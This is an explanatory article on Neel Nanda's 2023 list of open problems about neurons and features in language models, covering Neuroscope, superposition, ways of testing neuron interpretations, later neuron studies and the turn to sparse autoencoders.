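# Neel Nanda's open problems on learned features and neurons in language models

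## What the post proposed and how Neuroscope works

"Studying Learned Features in Language Models" is a list of 62 open research problems that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published on 19 January 2023 on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The problems concern which texts activate a language model's neurons and how far a single neuron stands for a single idea. The post was the last in Nanda's sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began on 28 December 2022, and it covers the ninth of the sequence's problem categories. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained neural network's parameters carry out.

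Nanda wrote the sequence for people new to the field. Every problem has a rough difficulty grade, from A (a few days to two weeks for a beginner with some preparation) to D (an ambitious idea that still needs a plan), and most in this post are graded A or B. A volunteer, Jay Bailey, made a spreadsheet where readers could sign up for a problem and look for collaborators. Nanda also supplied two tools. TransformerLens is a software library for reading and editing a model's internal activations. Neuroscope, new with this post, is a website with a page for each neuron of several small language models. Each page shows the texts that activate the neuron most.

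### Neurons, features and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. In an MLP layer, a matrix W_in maps the residual stream to a hidden state, an activation function reshapes the numbers in the hidden state, and a second matrix W_out maps them back. By "neuron" Nanda means one entry of that hidden state, measured after the activation function. Each neuron has its own input vector w_in and output vector w_out, and for a residual stream value r it contributes

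w_out · Act(w_in · r)

The product w_in · r is a single number that measures how far r points in the neuron's input direction. The activation function Act then transforms that number. GELU, a common choice, leaves an input of 3 almost unchanged and turns −3 into almost zero. The result scales w_out, and the layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons. A neuron can therefore change the residual stream only along one fixed line, by a larger or smaller amount, but that change can have several effects. In Nanda's example, a neuron activates on "ice cream" and its output vector makes "sundae", "parlour" and "cone" all more likely as the next word.

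A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the current text being Python code. Nanda's working assumption, taken from research on image models, was that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If that direction coincides with one neuron, the neuron is easy to interpret. Features might align with neurons because the activation function acts on each entry of the hidden state separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the coordinates of the residual stream lack. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Softmax Linear Units*, the Anthropic paper that most inspired the post and on which Nanda had worked.

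Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues mention one in an image model that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic, while neurons that respond to a single concept are monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons seemed to be especially common in language models.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three that lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which an activation function that removes negative values sets to zero. Features can interfere with each other when several are present at once, but that seldom happens if each feature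 is rare. Python code and romance novels rarely appear in the same passage, so a model loses little if the features for both share neurons. When Nanda wrote, the evidence for superposition was limited, and Elhage and colleagues called their own results moderate support.

### Why the MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. In the standard design, if the residual stream has d dimensions, an attention layer has about 4d² parameters and an MLP layer has about 8d², because its hidden state is usually four times as wide as the residual stream. Yet most of the early successes in reverse-engineering language models concerned attention. Researchers had studied in some depth the representations in BERT, a model for analysing text that Google released in 2018, but had done little similar work on models that generate text. Elhage and colleagues described the MLP layers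 as a major obstacle to further progress and reported that, before their paper, they had made very little headway on even the first MLP layer of any model.

As a partial solution, their paper proposed replacing GELU with a new activation function, SoLU, which multiplies each number by its softmax, a share that depends on how large the number is compared with the others in the layer. A single large value passes through almost unchanged, while four equal values of 1 each shrink to a quarter. This favours features represented by one neuron and weakens those spread across many. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. However, SoLU alone made the models perform worse. The extra normalisation step that restored performance also scales the spread-out features back up, so some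 features may have become harder to find than before. Many of the models on Neuroscope use SoLU, and the formula above needs a correction for them because each neuron's activation also depends on the other neurons in the layer.

Nanda wanted beginners' projects to give a clearer picture of which features exist inside models, and it hardly matters for this whether a neuron is monosemantic. He also wanted starting points for later work on how a model computes a given feature, where the relation between features and neurons matters a great deal. He did not expect the beginners' projects to reverse-engineer anything rigorously. He also thought that looking at neurons was a good way to start in the field because it takes almost no preparation.

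A researcher could either browse Neuroscope for neurons with an interesting pattern, or predict a feature that a model should have and then search for it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, later divided the field's feature studies the same way, into open-ended and targeted ones. Targeted search has the advantage of also working for features that don't line up with any neuron. Nanda was nonetheless more excited about browsing, because it can turn up things that nobody would have thought to predict.

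### From top texts to a tested guess

Neuroscope works by collecting max activating dataset examples. Nanda ran each model over a large body of text, recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token, and kept the 20 sequences with the highest activations for every neuron. The following figures come from *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), which describes a search tool built on this data. The site covered 25 models: a range of small SoLU and GELU models, four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and three models from the open Pythia family. Each sequence is 1,024 tokens long. The text depended on the model's training data. Nanda ran some models on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, others on 2 billion tokens of a mixed collection called the Pile, and the rest on 1.4 billion tokens of web text plus 0.3 billion of Python code.

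A visitor opens a neuron's page, reads the 20 texts and looks for what they have in common. Nanda highlights neuron 456 in a one-layer SoLU model. It activates on "the" after "love" in what seem to be the comment sections of arts and crafts blogs.

That description is only a guess, and Nanda advised trying to disprove it. For this he provided a tutorial on building an interactive version of Neuroscope, which shows how strongly the neuron activates on each token of any text the user types. A guess can be too broad or too narrow. An apparent cutlery neuron may respond only to forks, and an apparent romance-novel neuron may respond to all fiction, if most of the fiction in the corpus happened to be romance. To test a guess, the user writes some examples that should activate the neuron and others that should not. For neuron 456, one could try "love the" in a film review, or "like the" in a comment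 about knitting. If the film review activates it just as strongly, the craft blogs appeared in the sample by chance.

Deleting whole words may not show exactly which tokens a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron activates at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which the model receives as the four tokens " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Deleting either word stops the activation, while deleting everything before the phrase changes nothing. The neuron could be detecting the whole phrase, or it could be checking only for " E", "iff" and " Tower" and ignoring "el", and no edit to whole words would distinguish the two. Nanda conceded that the example was contrived and that few people would care about this difference, but he thought the same kind of mistake could hide larger differences.

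He therefore recommended working on the tokens directly: swapping each one for a random token, adding noise to each in turn, inserting random tokens between them, or cutting the text down to its last few tokens to see how much context the neuron needs. Small edits can also change the tokens by accident. For example, "Claire" may be one token after a space and two without it. GPT-style models pass information only forwards, so any text after the point of high activation can be ignored. It can't have helped cause the activation, even if it seems to fit the pattern.

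### What the top texts leave out

Even a guess that survives all this may describe only part of what a neuron does. Twenty sequences out of 2 billion tokens is about one sequence in 100,000, so a Neuroscope page shows only the extreme end of a neuron's range. A neuron might reach an activation of 10 on legal contracts and 6 on recipes. If the corpus holds at least 20 suitable contracts, they fill the whole page and no recipe appears, even if recipes are far more common and account for most of the neuron's activity. A consistent pattern is good evidence that the model represents the feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but it does not show that the neuron responds to nothing else. Garde and colleagues gave the same warning about their tool. Nanda also applied it to the SoLU paper, whose 60% figure is the share of neurons with a recognisable pattern in their top texts. He thought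 the paper showed much more convincingly that the neurons react strongly to their features than that they react only to them.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how badly this can mislead. The study collected the top sentences for the same BERT neurons on several datasets. Neuron 221 looked monosemantic on each dataset, but with a different meaning every time. Its top sentences were about song lyrics in a set of questions, described historical events or began with dates on Wikipedia, and told of someone taking an object out of a container in books. People found about two and a half distinct patterns per neuron on average. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

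Nanda's explanation was that several features each have a direction with a sizeable component along the same neuron, but the components differ in size. A dataset contains only some of these features, and the one with the largest component among those present accounts for all the top examples. Changing the dataset therefore brings a different feature to the top, even though the model is the same.

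It is unclear how far the finding carries over to Neuroscope. The "neurons" in the BERT study are coordinates of the vector that the final layer produces at a marker in front of each sentence. They are not hidden units of an MLP layer, and no activation function gives them the special status described above. There is therefore little reason to expect each coordinate to carry one meaning, which is consistent with the study finding the same illusion along random directions. MLP neurons might be less prone to the illusion. Nanda left the question open and made replicating the study on his own SoLU models one of the 62 problems.

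A partial remedy is to take the top texts from the same kind of data the model was trained on. Neuroscope largely does this, though only approximately for GPT-2, because OpenAI never released the training text and OpenWebText is an outside reconstruction. The remedy prevents a narrow dataset from hiding a neuron's strongest feature. Weaker features still don't appear, because examples of the strongest one fill the top spots, which is why Nanda considered the illusion a real problem.

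### Further checks

Nanda listed several ways to test a guess about a neuron with a different kind of evidence. The easiest is logit attribution, which examines a neuron's output, whereas the top texts show which inputs activate it. A model multiplies its final residual stream by a matrix W_U to get logits, the scores for every possible next token. Multiplying a neuron's w_out by the same matrix shows which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. If a neuron seems to detect base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits, it should raise the scores of tokens that occur in such strings. The method works best in the final layer, since later layers may transform the output of earlier neurons. It also misses neurons that help by suppressing wrong answers, and those that act by changing the overall size of the residual stream. A neuron that raises the score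 of the right token may also do other things, as the "ice cream" neuron does.

Ablation tests whether the model's predictions depend on the neuron. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero, or replaces it with its value on unrelated text, and measures how much worse the model predicts on text where the feature ought to matter. If the predictions get clearly worse, the neuron contributes something there, but the test doesn't show what. If they don't, that proves little, because other neurons may represent the same feature. Other parts of the model can also compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers delete an attention head that matters for picking the right name in a sentence, a later head performs its function instead.

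In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two similar texts, one with the feature and one without, and copies the neuron's activation from one run into the other. If the output shifts accordingly, the neuron helps cause the difference between the model's outputs on the two texts. This test is more specific than ablation, but it depends on a well-chosen pair of texts. It is also less reliable when the researcher patches a direction spanning many neurons, as for a feature in superposition. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Nanda also suggested approximating ablation by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's error.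 This estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero without another run of the model, but it assumes that the effect is linear.

A linear probe starts from the feature rather than the neuron. The researcher labels texts by whether they contain the feature and trains a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. If the probe does much better than the neuron alone, the neuron represents at most part of the feature. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the feature, at least not linearly, and Nanda advised checking this before searching for its neuron. With enough dimensions, a classifier can memorise its training examples, so Nanda recommended a separate test set and a control run with shuffled labels, which the probe should fail to learn. Even if the probe passes these checks, it shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use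 it.

Automatic detection is the check that most directly addresses the weakness of top texts. A program can label some features. A regular expression (a search pattern for strings of characters) finds dates and phone numbers, the language software spaCy marks verbs and pronouns, and a compiler can parse code. Nanda added that researchers could also ask GPT-3, then a leading language model. With labels on a large body of text, a researcher can compare the neuron with the feature at every level of activation, including the middle of the range, which Neuroscope never displays, and can count how often the neuron activates when the feature is absent. A researcher needs this evidence to call a neuron monosemantic. The method only works for features that a program can recognise, and in early 2023 these were more often syntax and code than the abstract concepts that Nanda hoped to find in the middle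 layers of larger models.

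## The 62 problems and what neuron studies found by 2024

Nanda grades the problems by difficulty from A, for beginners, to D, for ambitious projects. A beginner can do a B problem, but it takes at least several weeks. A C problem is hard or vague enough to fill an internship of two to three months. Of the 62 problems, 23 have grade A, 22 have B, and 16 have a range (A–B or B–C) because they have easier and harder versions. One problem, replicating a paper on factual recall (9.57), has grade C, and none has grade D.

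### Exploring Neuroscope (9.1–9.12)

Problem 9.1 is just to browse neurons at random and test the resulting guesses. The next few are to find particular types of neuron, most of which come from the SoLU paper. Nanda also took from that paper a rough picture of what neurons do in different layers. In this picture, early-layer neurons resemble sensory neurons and assemble raw tokens into more useful units, middle layers process concepts, and late-layer neurons resemble motor neurons and turn conclusions into output tokens.

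Detokenization neurons (9.3) are in the early layers. "Social security" is two tokens, and a detokenization neuron activates on the second only if it follows the first, so that later layers can treat the pair as one term. Retokenization neurons (9.5) do the reverse in late layers. If the model is going to output "nappies", which takes the three tokens " n", "app" and "ies", it still has to output the second and third in turn. Trigram neurons (9.4) activate on a pair of tokens and raise the score of a likely third, like the "ice cream" neuron. Nanda warned that retokenization and trigram neurons are easy to confuse, because a neuron could predict "ies" from " n" and "app" alone. Changing the words before "nappies" tells them apart, since only a retokenization neuron should depend on those words.

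Problem 9.6 is about context neurons, which activate throughout one kind of text, such as base64. Problem 9.2 is to find conceptual neurons in the middle layers of larger models. One example, from the SoLU paper, is a neuron that activates on numbers that implicitly describe groups of people.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for several of these types with sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses the single neuron that best predicts the feature. If a probe with a few more neurons does much better, the feature may be spread over several. The team probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

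The detokenization study used 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many single neurons distinguished the compound from its parts almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons activated on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but someone who read only its Neuroscope page would have taken it for a German neuron, because 16 of its top 20 texts there show it activating inside German words that begin with "Schönhe".

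A model can still use such neurons because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position. Suppose three neurons each activate at strength 1 on a few hundred pairs, and "social security" is the only pair that all three share. Their activations add up to 3 on "social security" and at most 2 on anything else, so a later layer can recognise the phrase with a simple threshold. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that behave much like this, with a summed activation that separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. This finding also answers problem 9.46, which was to find a feature that several neurons represent together.

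The context neurons found with probes were much cleaner, activating almost exclusively in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model's predictions worse in that context but barely changed them in others. Removing a French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

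Problems 9.8 and 9.9 ask for neurons whose obvious explanation is wrong, and researchers found some using probes. Several neurons each seemed to respond to the names of athletes in one sport. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most proved to respond to the sport in general, and the apparent hockey-player neuron seemed to be about Canada.

Problems 9.10 and 9.11 are about whether a neuron's effect on the output agrees with the texts that activate it. The two largely agreed for neurons that activate on the punctuation at the end of a sentence, since these neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones. The lowercase tokens whose scores they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help the model write web addresses.

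### Seeking out specific features (9.13–9.38)

The second group begins with a list of features to look for, covering syntax and grammar (9.13), proper nouns from surnames to monarchs (9.14), Python and other code (9.15–9.18), and the typesetting language LaTeX (9.19–9.20). Problem 9.21 is to find features for abstract concepts such as Christmas or sadness, which researchers had found in a model trained on images and text. Nanda suspected that these might appear only in much larger language models.

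Disambiguation neurons distinguish between different uses of the same token. Nanda's examples are "die" in Dutch, German and Afrikaans (9.22), "bat" as an animal or as sports equipment (9.23), and the various roles of a colon in Python (9.15). Sparse probing revealed a neuron that activates on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. In a six-layer SoLU model, Garde and colleagues counted eight neurons that respond to "apple". Five were about the company, two were about the fruit, and one was unclear.

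Garde and colleagues got this count from Neuron to Graph, a method that Alex Foote, Nanda and others published in 2023. It automates some of the token edits that Nanda had recommended. The program starts from the tokens that activate a neuron most, replaces the tokens before them to see which ones matter, and joins the important ones into a graph. Garde and colleagues' search tool, DeepDecipher, uses these graphs to look up neurons by token, which Neuroscope could not do. DeepDecipher found 20 neurons for "love", three for "hate" and none for "morose".

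Memory management neurons (9.24) would remove information from the residual stream once it is no longer needed. Layers only add to the stream, so information that one layer writes for the next stays there unless something removes it. A neuron can remove it if its output vector points opposite to its input vector. Ignoring biases and normalisation, suppose w_in has length 1, w_out = −w_in and w_in · r = 2, where r is the residual stream. The activation is GELU(2) ≈ 1.95, so the neuron adds −1.95 w_in to r and shrinks the component along w_in from 2 to about 0.05. If the component is −2, the activation is only about −0.05 and the component barely changes. The neuron therefore clears positive values but leaves negative ones mostly unchanged.

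In signal boosting neurons (9.25), the two vectors point the same way. If w_out = w_in, the component in the example would grow from 2 to 3.95. Nanda thought models might need this because the residual stream gets larger from layer to layer, so an important feature such as position would otherwise make up less and less of it.

The best evidence on both types comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, although that study aimed to find which neurons recur when the same model is retrained from a new random starting point. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most closely. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average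 difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

In the same models, almost all neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers, and few are universal. This is the kind of pattern to look for in problem 9.24, and it is compatible with memory management, but the study did not establish that these neurons erase anything and listed the finding among those not fully understood. The cosine similarity between the two vectors also reached only about −0.8, where −1 would mean exact opposites. At −0.8, with w_out still of length 1, the neuron in the example would leave a component of 0.44 instead of 0.05 and would also write in other directions.

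The universal neurons are relevant to several other problems. Problem 9.28 asks for families of neurons with parallel roles. The researchers found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each of which activates most on its letter alone and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. The researchers also found neurons that track a token's position in the text whatever the token is (Problem 9.33), mostly in the first three layers.

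Problems 9.29 to 9.32 concern neurons that work with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Nanda suggested looking for a neuron that stops a head from copying an earlier passage when the copy would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found a more general mechanism, in which neurons switch heads off. A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far. If it puts all of it on the marker at the start of the text, the head has little effect, because that marker usually contributes almost nothing. In the median head, the marker's contribution was about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. One neuron in layer 4 pushes a head in layer 5 to attend more to the marker. When the researchers removed the neuron's influence on the head, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

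The last problems in the group (9.35–9.38) concern linear probes. In the 2023 study, single neurons matched programming languages and facts about people better in larger models, while the results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some simple features, the smallest models had the closest match, possibly because a large model has enough neurons to represent abbreviations, Python constants and online text in all capitals separately, and so relies less on one neuron for capital letters. The study probed only MLP neurons, so it did not settle whether some features are easier to recover from the residual stream or from attention layers (9.36).

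### Curiosities about neurons (9.39–9.55)

Problem 9.40 is to find out what the distribution of a neuron's activations looks like. Problem 9.41 is to find out whether neurons with heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than in a normal distribution, are more often monosemantic. In the 2024 study, the input to the activation function was close to normally distributed for most neurons. For universal neurons, the small group that recurs across training runs, it was usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single rare feature. Universal neurons also tended to have clear interpretations, so the answer to 9.41 seems to be yes, at least for this group.

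It is much harder to show that a neuron is monosemantic over its whole range (9.44). The context neurons of Gurnee and colleagues (2023) were good candidates because the researchers had recorded their activation on every token in the data, not just the tokens that activated them most. The researchers still did not claim to have proven monosemanticity. Many code neurons stop activating inside code comments, and the French neuron also activates on French names in other languages. A neuron could also respond to a second feature that is too rare to appear in any practical sample.

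Another of their neurons identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings. The score was misleadingly high because the test compared titles with randomly chosen other tokens, very few of which were headings.

Problem 9.50 asks whether some neurons systematically suppress the correct next token. The 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues found many. In the second half of the model, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens become steadily more common, until neurons that lower such scores outnumber them near the end. Neurons that suppress years, for example, activate far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers proposed that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the model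 from becoming overconfident.

They also found a neuron in the final layer that logit attribution would have missed, because the neuron has almost no direct effect on any token's score despite its unusually large weights. It makes the residual stream larger. The model rescales the stream to a standard size before computing the scores, so everything else in the stream shrinks and the scores move closer together. When the researchers increased the neuron's activation, the model became less certain overall, while the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same. In some cases more activation made the model more certain, so the mechanism may be more complicated than this.

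Problem 9.55 is to find a neuron that the current token hardly affects. The position neurons are one example, and another is a neuron that activates if the previous token contains a comma. Problem 9.47 is to remove some of the neurons that share a feature and see what happens. The study did not test this, but it found a surprising amount of duplication, including 105 neurons for the marker at the start of the text. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. The duplicates may share a frequent feature but differ in their rarer ones, or their separate errors may average out.

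Nanda also asked whether neurons correspond between his GELU and SoLU models, which started from identical weights and saw the same data in the same order (9.53). The low share of universal neurons gives some reason to doubt that many would match, but those GPT-2 models started from different weights, so the question remains open. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% are still universal at later stages. Removing them made the model's predictions significantly worse.

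### Miscellaneous problems (9.56–9.62)

The last seven problems have little in common. One is to test whether models recognise clause boundaries or only attend to nearby words (9.56). Three are to replicate earlier work: a method for locating the neurons involved in recalling facts (9.57), the BERT illusion on SoLU models (9.58), and any BERT study on GPT-2 (9.60). Problem 9.59 is to find interpretable combinations of neurons, and the field later turned to dictionary learning for this. Problem 9.61 is to add a feature to Neuroscope.

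For problem 9.62, the researcher collects about the top 1,000 texts instead of the top 20 and checks whether a neuron has a single meaning within each band of activation, as in the example of contracts and recipes.

### Automatic descriptions of every neuron

A whole model has too many neurons to browse by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Given texts marked with a neuron's activations, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the explanation, predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score measured how closely those predictions followed the real values.

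OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower for larger models. Changing the activation function of the model under study raised scores, which is relevant to Nanda's question of whether SoLU neurons are easier to interpret (9.51).

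A high score did not guarantee a correct explanation either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the stated concept, and whether it plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had many errors on the first test, and the neurons they described showed little or no causal effect on the second.

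By October 2024 the method had become cheaper and its scores had risen. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, at a cost of about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. A small model trained for the purpose wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a second one chose the candidate that best predicted the neuron's activations. In this type of model a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so every neuron received a description for each direction. For example, one neuron's activation is lowest on texts about the Pacific Northwest and highest on phrases such as "east coast".

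On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert was one of the authors and tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the program chose from 25. The automatic descriptions still led, by 0.38 to 0.34, when a general-purpose model replaced the specially trained judge. Because the scores depend so much on the judge, they are hard to compare with OpenAI's average of 0.151, which also came from a different model and different texts.

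Choi and colleagues still scored each description mainly on the 20 texts with the highest activations, plus five random ones. This can penalise a very vague description, but it barely tests whether the description fits moderate activations. They noticed "bible" neurons that activated on texts unrelated to the Bible, and suggested superposition as a possible cause. The project therefore automated the first step of Nanda's method, guessing what a neuron represents from its top texts, far more successfully than the later checks.

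### What the tracking sheets record

Volunteers could report their progress in Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* or in a later version with search filters, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Both have one column for finished work and another for work in progress. In March 2026, both columns in the later version were empty for every problem in this category.

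This is weak evidence that nobody worked on them. The later version is also blank for problems that have finished work listed in Bailey's spreadsheet, such as how a small transformer sorts a list (3.1) or how models add numbers (2.37). It also does not list *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* under this category, though Nanda co-wrote it.

Published studies gave substantial answers on context neurons (9.6), features shared by several neurons (9.46), position neurons (9.33), the distribution of activations in GELU models (9.40, 9.41) and neurons that suppress the right token (9.50). In each case, researchers could compute an answer across a whole model from automatic labels, activation statistics or the weights. The studies gave only partial answers on memory management (9.24) and true monosemanticity (9.44).

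The same studies barely addressed questions specific to SoLU, such as how its activations are distributed (9.42, 9.43) and whether the BERT illusion carries over (9.58), partly because the largest of them used GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, which don't use that activation function. They also barely covered retokenization neurons (9.5), neurons that clean up interference between features (9.26), and features spread so thinly that no single neuron activates much (9.48). Top texts are little help in finding such thinly spread features, because they show only one neuron at a time.

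## How sparse autoencoders changed the research direction

Problem 9.59 is the closest problem on Nanda's list to sparse autoencoders, which soon displaced browsing neurons. In it, Nanda suggests running dimensionality reduction on neuron activations from a lot of text and checking whether the resulting directions are easier to interpret. He preferred linear methods because each output is a direction in neuron space. He thought non-negative matrix factorisation was especially promising because its outputs tend to be sparse, meaning that most are zero on any given token. Its inputs can't be negative, so GELU activations need a workaround, such as setting the negative ones to zero.

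Dimensionality reduction describes a layer with fewer directions than it has neurons, so it has to merge some of the layer's features if they are in superposition. Dictionary learning instead looks for a large set of directions, usually more than there are neurons, and describes each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers record a language model's activations on a lot of text and train the SAE to rebuild them, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Let x be the activations of an MLP layer at one token. In the version used by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the SAE first computes

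f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

and then the reconstruction

x̂ = W_d f + b

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The vector b is a baseline that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, while c sets a threshold for each feature. Training looks for the weights that minimise, on average,

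‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ. With the first term alone, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy its input using any number of its features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

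A dictionary for a layer with two neurons might contain three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with an L1 penalty of 2.8. It is also 2 times the third direction, with a penalty of 2.0. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the loss is lower when only the third feature is active. The encoder has to learn to produce this solution, because the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and all three features appear active until W_e and c suppress the first two.

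The example also shows two weaknesses. If the first two features had in fact occurred together at those strengths, the penalty would still have been lower for the third, so the method depends on such coincidences being rare. The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third feature's activation is 1.95, not 2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several later designs that avoid this shrinkage, including TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature.

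### The first dictionaries

Two studies in the autumn of 2023 supported the use of SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and scored their features with OpenAI's automated explanation method. With dictionaries twice as wide as the residual stream, the features scored well above random directions and above directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This comparison is close to the experiment in problem 9.59, but it leaves out non-negative matrix factorisation. The SAE features' advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Results on MLP layers were mixed because many of the learned features never activated.

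Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on the MLP layer directly. They had first tried to build models without superposition, the approach that had led to SoLU, but gave it up because a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict four equally common next tokens. If it activates for only one of them, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it activates for two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

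"Towards Monosemanticity" describes SAEs trained on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% at the lowest activations to 98% at high ones. The feature would have been easy to miss by looking at individual neurons, since only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 texts, and it had a single example. The feature's direction has sizeable components along at least 27 neurons, which makes it a good candidate for problem 9.48, the search for a feature spread thinly across a layer. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

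To compare features with neurons, one author scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. He rated examples from the whole range of activation, to avoid the bias of looking only at the texts that activated each one most. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a guess, and 12 for features, where he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One rater from the research team is weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. Given only an explanation of a feature, Anthropic's model Claude identified which tokens the feature makes more likely with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. The gap may be smaller in other models, since this one's layer had only 512 neurons, which left little room for any feature to have its own neuron.

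### A new unit for the same catalogue

In 2024 researchers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to production models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as examples. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers would not have to train their own.

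On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the introduction of his sequence saying he no longer recommended it as "a reliable source of problems worth working on". He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what it lacked, calling them "one of the more interesting areas around today".

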